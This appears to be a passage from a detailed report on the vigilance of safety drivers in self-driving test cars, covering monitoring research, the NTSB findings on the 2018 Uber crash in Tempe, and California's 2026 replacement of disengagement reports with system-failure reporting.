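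Researchers also disagree about what makes monitoring hard. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasize that supervising automation demands so little that the mind wanders, and they cite studies in which people rated it as less work than driving. Greenlee and colleagues' participants, however, found it demanding and stressful. Both could be right, because searching a road for hazards is hard work, sitting behind a wheel that turns by itself is not, and a driver may shift between the two. Drivers need rest when searching has worn them out and may need something to do when they are bored.

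*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* reports that people whose vigilance has declined are easily distracted and likely to turn to activities other than driving. A safety driver's phone use may therefore result from poor monitoring as well as cause it.

### Trust in a steady machine

The best-known experiments on complacency come from aviation research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 participants.

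The 24 participants kept a moving target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The computer caught 14 malfunctions in every block for some participants and 9 for others, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9.

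The people with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a steady computer caught far fewer, even though half of them had the worse version, which missed seven malfunctions in every block. Whether the steady computer caught 14 or 9 malfunctions in each block made no significant difference, but with 24 people spread over four schedules, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, the experiment suggests that a machine's consistency can make people less watchful even when the machine isn't very good. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the automatic correction. The people who had worked with a steady computer improved but never caught up with the others.

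A test car's software changes with each release, which may keep its drivers more alert, as the alternating computer did. A car that repeats one route with the same software for weeks is more like the steady computer.

In the 1993 paper, participants whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Watching is most of a safety driver's job, so this is a strong argument against adding other tasks. A driver who also has to label events on a tablet is more like the participants who had a joystick and fuel pumps to attend to. However, all the participants had frequent reminders to keep watching, because even the better of the two computers missed a malfunction every five minutes on average.

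### From the simulator to a test loop

A safety driver gets far fewer reminders that the software can fail than a volunteer in an experiment does. Waymo's report for 2025 works out to one disengagement every 19,234 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 770 hours of driving, or 96 eight-hour shifts. Drivers also take over at times that companies don't report, but a failure serious enough to be reported may come only once in several months of full-time work, which is longer than any experiment can keep a volunteer waiting. *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarizes laboratory studies in which people detected rarer signals less accurately and more slowly. Experiments with volunteers may therefore underestimate how much a safety driver misses.

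Of the 20 studies of partly automated driving that McWilliams and Ward list, none used a drive of more than an hour, and only two took place on real roads. The participants are usually ordinary drivers, even in recent work. For *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of displays meant to help with failures that set off no alarm, researchers in Guangzhou recruited 48 drivers with an average age of 27.5. Participants had to have held a license for two years and be familiar with driver-assistance features, but they did not have to be professional safety drivers.

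Professional safety drivers may do better, although the wartime radar observers were trained professionals too. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies, who had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years. Their employers had looked for quick responses and good driving habits. Some of the drivers supervised systems that could pull over when they detected trouble but did not prompt the driver to take control. These drivers had to keep judging whether the car could cope, and take over before danger arose if it couldn't. The interviews are useful for understanding what the work demands, but they can't show how many hazards the drivers missed, because drivers can't recall hazards they never noticed.

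Some features of real roads should make monitoring easier than it was in the laboratory. A cyclist usually stays in view longer than a skip of the clock's pointer lasts, and people are more likely to notice longer signals. Tasks with many things to watch can also hold attention better than a single dial. In several experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although participants still missed some signals. A busy downtown street is more like those displays than like Mackworth's clock, but a quiet road at night may not be.

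Driving a fixed loop can also narrow a driver's attention. When signals tend to appear in certain places on a display, people concentrate on those places and neglect the rest. A safety driver who has ridden the same loop 200 times knows that the car hesitates at one left turn and brakes late at another, and can be ready for both. But the driver has little reason to expect anything on the long straight stretch in between, and is likely to be least attentive there if a pedestrian steps out.

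### Rarer failures and more misses

Better software fails less often, but the driver may miss a larger share of the failures that remain. A road test becomes safer only if the number of failures falls faster than that share rises. In the following illustrative example, the driver takes over for every failure they don't miss, so the number of unhandled failures is the total multiplied by the share missed.

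| Per 1,000 miles (illustrative) | Failures | Share missed | Takeovers | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early software, attentive driver | 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Better software, equally attentive driver | 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Better software, less attentive driver | 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Much better software, driver misses half | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Between the first row and the third, the software becomes ten times better, but the test is no safer. If every takeover counts as a disengagement, miles per disengagement still rise from 101 to 1,111. If the less attentive driver missed 20 percent of the software's errors instead of 10, the test would be twice as dangerous as with the early software, yet miles per disengagement would be even higher, at 1,250.

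The second and third rows have the same software but different drivers. The less attentive driver leaves ten times as many failures unhandled, but the disengagement rate falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. A few easier routes could also cause a 9 percent fall, and anyone who noticed it would take it for progress. A company could therefore lose most of the benefit of its safety drivers without seeing anything unusual in its disengagement rate.

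Good enough software eventually makes up for poor monitoring, because a driver cannot miss more than all of the failures. Once failures fall below 0.1 per 1,000 miles, even a sleeping driver misses fewer of them than the attentive driver did with the early software. The most dangerous period is in between, when failures are rare enough for drivers to stop expecting them but still common enough to hurt someone. Nobody can locate that period from the disengagement rate, since it depends on the share of failures that drivers miss. The tenfold rise in the example is a guess, because the simulator studies measured how detection changes within a single drive, not over months as the software improves.

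A low disengagement rate also makes it harder to defend the cost of safety staff. If the car has needed help only a few times this month, a manager may reasonably ask why it needs two people or why shifts can't be longer. AVSC recommends a second crew member only for early testing, and companies decide when that stage ends. Uber went from two people to one before the Tempe crash. If two people together miss 2 percent of failures and one person alone misses 10 percent, then at one failure per 1,000 miles, removing the second person makes unhandled failures five times as common. The disengagement rate would still fall from 0.98 to 0.90 per 1,000 miles, which the manager who made the cut could cite as an improvement.

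### What helps a driver keep watching

Mackworth found that the simplest remedy, telling people to concentrate, had no effect. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Short pauses can also help. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, participants watched for double steps on a clock and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Detection and reaction times deteriorated much less among those who paused for 30 seconds every five minutes than among those who worked without pauses.

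Breaks therefore have better experimental support than the other remedies, but AVSC's 15-minute break after every two hours may not be enough. If a safety driver's attention declines as quickly as it does in the laboratory, most of the decline comes in the first half hour, and the driver remains less attentive for the next hour and a half. Two trained people could trade places every 30 minutes. A driver alone in the car could instead drive manually for a few minutes, since participants in *Mind the road* maintained their response times when they drove themselves. The company would log fewer automated miles, but such a planned takeover would not have met California's definition of a disengagement.

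Companies also try to keep tired people from driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists a fatigue management program for the company's vehicle operators. Such a program can prevent the worst lapses, but even a well-rested person can lose vigilance within half an hour. Rest also doesn't keep drivers from trusting the software too much.

If the driver and a second person each miss 10 percent of failures and their lapses are unrelated, only 1 percent of failures get past both. But their lapses may coincide, because they sit through the same uneventful miles and each may assume the other is watching. If the second person catches only half of what the driver misses, 5 percent of failures still get through. The aviation experiments support a more modest reason for having two people, which is that one can handle the tablet and the notes while the other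 only has to watch the road.

The gaze monitoring that AVSC recommends can detect a driver looking down at a phone, but it is less useful against daydreaming, because a driver can look straight at a pedestrian while thinking about something else. The vigilance decrement also appears in tasks that people do by listening or by touch, so where the eyes point cannot fully explain it. An alarm that sounds when the driver looks away may still help by interrupting the task, much as Mackworth's telephone call did. This is a guess, because none of the experiments described here tested such a camera on safety drivers. The case for using cameras to enforce a phone ban is stronger.

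Planted test events would give drivers more to detect when real failures are rare. In the laboratory, people who train with frequent signals detect more of them later, even after the signals become rare. This supports AVSC's recommendation to train drivers on closed courses where instructors trigger faults. It may also be a reason to repeat the training once the software has improved and drivers see few failures on the road. A company can't safely trigger faults on a public road, but it could show a harmless symbol on the windshield at unpredictable times and ask the driver to press a button. However, drivers may get better at spotting the symbols without getting better at spotting real hazards, such as cyclists.

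Feedback is harder to give in a test car than in Mackworth's laboratory, because a driver who misses a failure usually never finds out. For example, the car might drift toward a parked truck and correct itself without the driver noticing. Engineers could search the logs for such moments and review them with the driver. Together with planted events, this would let the company estimate the share of failures its drivers miss, as Templeton proposed.

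SAE International's guidance for testing prototypes on public roads, J3018, and AVSC's recommendations give companies a common set of practices. A company that follows them will probably have more attentive drivers than one that doesn't. To learn whether its own drivers are attentive enough, it still has to measure what they miss, and repeat the measurement each time the software improves.

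## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car was driving itself, and its only occupant was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. According to Business Insider, Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a crash involving a self-driving car.

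The NTSB adopted its report 20 months later. Its investigators had the software's log, video from a camera pointed at Vasquez, and her phone records, so they could work out what the car and its driver were doing in the seconds before the impact.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the median, 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk.

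Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact. Less than half a second later, the car's radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
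| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions, but whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions. Each time it changed Herzberg's classification from "vehicle" to "unknown object", it treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared, although it had been tracking her across the road for seconds. The software also made no allowance for jaywalking. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person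 as a pedestrian and measured their movement, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then began action suppression, a one-second delay in emergency braking, without alerting Vasquez. The car was slowing slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

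When that one second was over, the software calculated that even the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed it to sound an alarm and slow down gently in such cases, which it set out to do 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez had looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

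### Why the car did not brake

Action suppression delayed the car's response whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g, or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it used the delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

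False alarms were a problem for the software. Engineers told Business Insider that the cars sometimes stopped for the shadows of tree branches, though Uber said they stopped only for branches in the road. A car that brakes hard at 45 mph for a shadow can be hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions.

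The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the delay with the rule that the car would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Together, the delay and the rule left the driver as the only protection in the worst emergencies, and the driver got no warning when one began.

A rough calculation from the investigators' figures suggests that removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg. The software limited how fast braking could build up, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking and had only 1.2 seconds. Even if braking had started at once, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. The limits on braking made a larger difference. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet, and Herzberg was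 roughly 73 feet ahead. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might well have hit her anyway, but much more slowly.

The errors in classification and prediction mattered most because they used up more than four seconds. Uber later simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers already knew which crash the new software had to avoid, but the car could have stopped in time even if the software had responded much later.

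The Volvo XC90 had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

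After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo which system would have priority. When testing resumed nine months later, both systems were running. Running both therefore did require technical changes, but the companies could make them fairly quickly once they had a strong enough reason.

Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails, gave more detail on the other suspected motive, which was to give Uber's new chief executive a smooth ride. In November 2017, a member of the product team sent out requirements for a public demonstration at the end of 2018. The requirements allowed only one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. A few weeks after that, they restored some of the swerving but not the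 hard braking.

But in their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, arguing that sudden maneuvers were risky if the safety driver didn't take over in time and other motorists weren't paying attention. This fits what Uber told the NTSB. The evidence for the smooth-ride motive is the timing and the opinion of unnamed employees, one of whom pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The emails were sent two days apart, which is suggestive, but engineers had probably been discussing such a major change for longer.

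The two explanations are compatible, because a needless emergency stop is dangerous and unpleasant for passengers. False alarms are the better documented explanation. The demonstration may have made it easier for managers to accept a car that relied so heavily on its driver.

### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez had joined Uber in June 2017 and received a performance reward for the last quarter of that year. About 15 minutes before she drove out of the garage, the in-car camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the center console. According to the streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the entire drive. Business Insider identified the show as the talent contest *The Voice*.

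The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34 percent of that time looking down toward the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. She took that look on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

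Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the tablet on which drivers reported problems. But the tablet's log shows no input during the 19 minutes before the crash.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The lower figure allows for a curve in the road, where drivers don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was 243 feet ahead and had just entered the next lane. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time.

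The NTSB's estimate of how long the driver could have waited before braking looks cautious. The agency seems to have subtracted the roughly 2 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds available. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, and a calculation based on distance shows that the driver could have waited more than 2.5 seconds.

Investigators who visited the crash site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than in Uber's video, which makes it look as if nobody could have seen Herzberg until about two seconds before the impact. In a test four days after the crash, a police officer driving toward the site saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but the officer was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so it doesn't show how soon an ordinary driver would have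 noticed her.

Vasquez is a clear case of a driver who didn't see the hazard. Nothing in the video or the logs suggests that she noticed Herzberg and waited to see what the software would do. Once she looked up, she had about a second, which is little more than a normal reaction time.

She had also taken over promptly earlier in the drive. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was switching off. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and turned the ADS back on. Unlike the failure that killed Herzberg, this switch-off was announced, but her response shows no sign that she was reluctant to have a takeover on her record.

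The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes and had put a phone in place before leaving the garage, so her attention hadn't simply faded over a long shift. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg asked why anyone would behave like this and pointed to her 73 successful trips on the route.

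His explanation is plausible, but a camera can't record what a driver expects of the software. Some people would watch a television show during a monotonous job however often the car made mistakes. Either way, a company that depends on one person's attention has to check whether that person is paying attention.

### One person in the car

When Vasquez began her training, Uber's test cars carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and record unusual events. Vasquez started in the second role. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs, and on October 25 it switched her training to driving alone.

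Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for the driver to do, and that using one person per car allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Employees told Business Insider that this let the company log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers, and that working alone was the safety drivers' biggest complaint. A software engineer compared the extra work to looking at a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time.

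The extra work didn't distract Vasquez on the night of the crash, since she hadn't touched the tablet for 19 minutes. But a second person might have seen Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed that Vasquez was watching a television show. The NTSB saw the second operator partly as a way to remind the driver what the job was.

Once drivers worked alone, it was also harder for Uber to find out when they broke the rules, because few colleagues could see what they did. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, and managers usually watched the video from inside the cars only after someone had reported a possible violation. Nobody ever reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a video of her before the crash.

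Managers carried out few reviews, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, which should have worried them. Uber retrained nine of the operators and fired the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal in such cases. The true number of violations was probably higher, because managers checked so rarely.

More checks would have taken little of the supervisors' time. The Tempe center had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so watching ten minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken each supervisor a little over two and a half hours a week. Ten minutes of video from a drive like Vasquez's last one would almost certainly have shown her looking down repeatedly.

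Uber's self-driving unit had no operational safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an additional duty and had no experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions a technical team called System Safety, so some people did work on the safety of the technology. The company covered its ban on phone use during Vasquez's first week of training, she signed a general agreement to follow the driver policies, and posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. Uber failed by seldom checking whether drivers obeyed it.

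### Robbie Miller's warning

On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber's leadership about the test program. Fortune (2018) described him as the head of the company's self-driving truck operations and quoted from the email, which The Information had obtained. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behavior by the operator or the technology. He wrote that in February a car had been damaged "nearly every other day".

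These figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, but the company's list for the NTSB has only 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, and the test car hit something in only two of them. The list covers cars in autonomous mode. Miller may also have counted damage from manual driving and minor damage such as scraped curbs; otherwise, the list was incomplete.

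He had recommended fixes for much of what the NTSB later criticized. He called for better training and more than one operator in each car. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also thought Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85 percent and still collect the safety data it needed. In Tempe, a cut that large would have left about six of the 40 cars, with more than enough staff to put two people in each.

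Miller left Uber three days after sending the email, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). The crash happened two days later, which left Uber too little time to retrain its drivers but enough to put a second person back in the cars or stop testing. Fortune (2018) cites The Information's report that Uber discussed his concerns in its safety review after Herzberg's death.

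### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip" by her own phone.

The NTSB named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing their automation complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture." It also cited Herzberg, whom it described as impaired, for crossing outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation for insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

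Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The median also had an X-shaped brick surface that looked like a footpath to the road. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash. But jaywalking is a normal part of city traffic. Uber trained its drivers to expect it, and drivers told investigators that they saw it routinely, yet the company's software did not account for it.

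Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before testing begins. Arizona had not changed its rules by the time of the NTSB's report in November 2019, so other companies could still test there without applying, as Uber had.

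### Did the pursuit of fewer takeovers play a part?

The evidence doesn't support a direct link between disengagement counts and the Tempe crash. Arizona required no disengagement reports, as Lee (2018) noted a few days after the crash, so a takeover by Vasquez that evening would not have appeared in any state's figures.

In its California report for 2018, Uber listed 70,165 interventions in 26,899 miles, or 2.6 per mile, according to Consumer Watchdog. That doesn't suggest the company was hiding takeovers. If it had wanted to look good in the state's figures, it could have left out routine ones, as Waymo did.

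The NTSB mentions California's disengagement count only when it compares state regulations. It cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company could reduce disengagements by making its system switch itself off less readily, which might mean operating closer to the limits of safety. The agency doesn't list the count among the causes of the crash.

The best evidence for an indirect link comes from Uber. According to Business Insider, the company acknowledged in its November 2018 safety report that some of its ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives." The article says that when managers focus too much on miles driven without human help, employees may feel pressure not to take control even when they should. It isn't clear how much of this explanation is Uber's and how much is the reporter's. Companies rarely volunteer that their own targets were harmful, so the admission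 makes it more credible that some Uber drivers avoided taking control on other shifts, though it can't explain why Vasquez was watching television.

Uber's pursuit of miles and smooth rides is more useful for explaining decisions that managers and engineers made months earlier:

| Decision | Reason given to the NTSB | Evidence that miles or smooth rides mattered |
|---|---|---|
| One person in the car instead of two | The tablet simplified the work, and more cars could test | Strong for miles, since Uber itself cited the larger number of cars |
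| No hard braking for one second, or in unavoidable collisions | False alarms | Moderate for smooth rides, from the timing and employees' accounts |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Radar interference and conflicting commands | None |
| Drivers' videos rarely reviewed | None | None directly |

The clearest connection is between pressure to drive more miles and the removal of the second operator. That pressure, like the pressure the former Uber driver Ryan Kelley described, was not pressure to take over less often.

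Uber's wish to have more cars on the road explains its decision to remove the second person better than confidence in the software does. Landsberg suggested that Uber made the decision because "everything was going so well," and called this automation complacency on the company's part. But according to Uber's own figures, its cars were still failing to reach the target of 13 miles per intervention by March 2018, so managers knew that drivers often had to step in.

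Any link between the pressure to log miles and Uber's neglect of the camera videos is an inference. No document or witness quoted in these accounts gives that pressure as the reason. Supervisors trying to keep cars on the road may have had little time to watch videos, and firing more drivers would have left cars idle. But Uber had no safety manager and might have neglected the videos even without that pressure.

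### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its locations the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and in May 2018 the company closed its self-driving operation in Tempe and laid off Vasquez. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), Uber commissioned an outside review by the law firm LeClairRyan and former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart, who warned that a safety culture doesn't develop instantly after a disaster.

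Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians who cross mid-block. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast.

Uber told the NTSB that these changes to braking had not produced more false alarms at 25 mph. This doesn't prove that its earlier fear was unfounded, because it had tested at up to 45 mph in Tempe. At higher speeds, the software has to react to objects farther away, and a needless emergency stop is more dangerous.

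Uber went back to putting two people in each car. It laid off hundreds of its backup drivers, the Los Angeles Times reported, and introduced "mission specialists" with more rigorous training. No one could spend more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and a break was compulsory after two. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who had to review the video. This system would very probably have caught Vasquez looking away on her first lap.

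These measures deal mainly with drivers who don't see a hazard. Uber made other changes that could help drivers who see one but hesitate to take over. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The company promised to find other measures of progress, and it told Business Insider that it had abolished bonuses for reaching project milestones, which it said only a few people had received. A former engineer had blamed those bonuses for "everything that drives bad behaviors." But the accounts of the reforms include no promise that taking over would not count against drivers.

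In October 2019, Uber set up a six-member advisory board to review its self-driving policies, as the outside review had recommended (VentureBeat, *Uber announces independent self driving safety and responsibility board*, 2019). In an update the following August, Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, 2020).

The NTSB judged that the new crews and cameras "begin" to address the failures it had found. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the federal road safety agency, told the Los Angeles Times that safety had never been Uber's first priority and that companies shouldn't test driverless cars on public roads at all.

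### Prosecution and blame

Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, who had reviewed the case for prosecutors in neighboring Maricopa County, announced that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

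Some Uber employees thought that Vasquez had received too much of the blame. After colleagues learned about the television show and an earlier felony conviction, one told Business Insider, "People were blaming everything on her." A software developer complained that the unit refused to take responsibility and blamed Vasquez and Herzberg, although everyone knew that the software had trouble recognizing what its sensors detected. Uber's public language could also direct attention to the driver. In a letter to Congress, Uber (2020) expressed deep regret and described the car as having been "under human supervision." By then, the NTSB had established that Vasquez wasn't supervising the car and that Uber had rarely checked whether its drivers were doing so.

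Vasquez bore serious responsibility. She knew the rule against using a phone and broke it throughout the drive, and she would probably have had time to stop if she had been watching. But Uber knew that drivers broke this rule, because by February 2018 it had caught 18 other operators using their phones. It still sent drivers out without a colleague who might have noticed, and it relied on them to handle emergencies in which its software would not brake hard. This left little to prevent a death when a driver stopped paying attention.

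The NTSB determined the probable cause of the crash, but its investigations do not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages. Vasquez's plea ended the criminal case without a trial, and Uber settled privately with the family, so no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

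## What replaced the count in California

California's new rules, which took effect on April 28, 2026, ended the disengagement reports. A company now has to report a safety driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure." The final text, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines this as a malfunction in the automated driving system (ADS) or another vehicle system that prevents the ADS from "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis." The definition also covers situations in which the ADS's driving is "degraded or inhibited."

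### What companies now report

Companies report each month's system failures by the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. Each entry gives the date, time and cause, along with coordinates precise to about 11 meters. The coordinates could show that a company's cars keep failing at the same intersection, whereas the old reports gave only the type of road. Companies do not have to report which car was involved, its software version or how quickly the driver responded.

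The rules also require other data:

| Report | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | The ADS slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than about 0.5 g for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Monthly |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly |
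| Mileage | Each car's miles in autonomous mode, with separate totals for driverless tests | Monthly |
| Crashes | Any crash in the state that federal rules make reportable | Federal deadlines |
| Police notices | An officer alleges that a car broke a traffic law in autonomous mode | 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |

The report on immobilizations closes one gap in the old rule, under which a driverless car could block a lane without disengaging.

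Police notices began on July 1, 2026. Reporting of system failures, hard braking, immobilizations and monthly mileage became mandatory on August 26, which was 120 days after the rules took effect. September was the first full month of mandatory reporting, and its system failure reports are due on October 15.

The new reporting sections don't require a final disengagement report. Under the old schedule, companies would have filed one by January 1, 2027, for the year beginning December 2025. The reports for the year ending November 2025 therefore appear to be the last, which leaves almost nine months of testing covered by neither the old reports nor the new ones. Some of the missing data may reach the DMV, because a company that applies to test without a driver has to list its system failures for the previous year.

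The new data also cover some cars in commercial service. The California DMV's February 2026 outline of the rules includes system failures, immobilizations and mileage during deployment. Assembly Bill 3061 would have extended the disengagement reports to these cars in 2024, keeping the old measure and its problems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Robotaxi companies still have separate obligations to the Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

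### Why the DMV dropped disengagements

The California DMV first planned to collect more data on disengagements. Its *Express Terms*, a later draft of the rules, still contains the text of that abandoned proposal, apparently the one the agency published in April 2025. Companies would have reported monthly, and disengagements would have included any switch-off of automated driving that the test driver considered "appropriate". Planned tests and trips to the edge of the permitted area would have been exempt. Each entry would have identified the car, its software version and whoever ended automated driving, and classified any software error by type, such as perception, prediction or motion planning.

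This proposal would have fixed one problem with the old rule, which let companies decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. But it would also have required companies to report nearly every precautionary takeover to the state, so cautious drivers would have made their employers look worse.

The California DMV received many written comments and held a hearing in San Francisco on June 10, 2025. Manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transportation agencies attended, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In its final reasons, the DMV wrote that unnamed "stakeholders" had asked it to have companies report system failures instead of disengagements. They argued that companies would otherwise spend effort reporting routine switch-offs unrelated to safety. The DMV had already planned to use system failures in its rules for commercial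 service, and it extended the measure to testing.

The agency accepted the argument. It concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and it wanted to keep "conservative safety practices" out of the new data. It did not mention the concern that drivers might hold back from taking over.

The DMV described the old rule as covering "any deactivation", which was too broad but fits the abandoned proposal well. It may have confused the two, since its February press release cited the old requirement as section 227.56, the requirement's number in the proposal, instead of 227.50.

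Although the commenters were right that a count of every takeover would have been hard to interpret, the DMV could have kept the detailed entries and stopped treating the total as a score. Consumer Watchdog had used the descriptions in those entries to find that many of Cruise's disengagements involved a poor response to other drivers. Under the new rule, takeovers like these may not appear at all.

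### Three takeovers under the new rule

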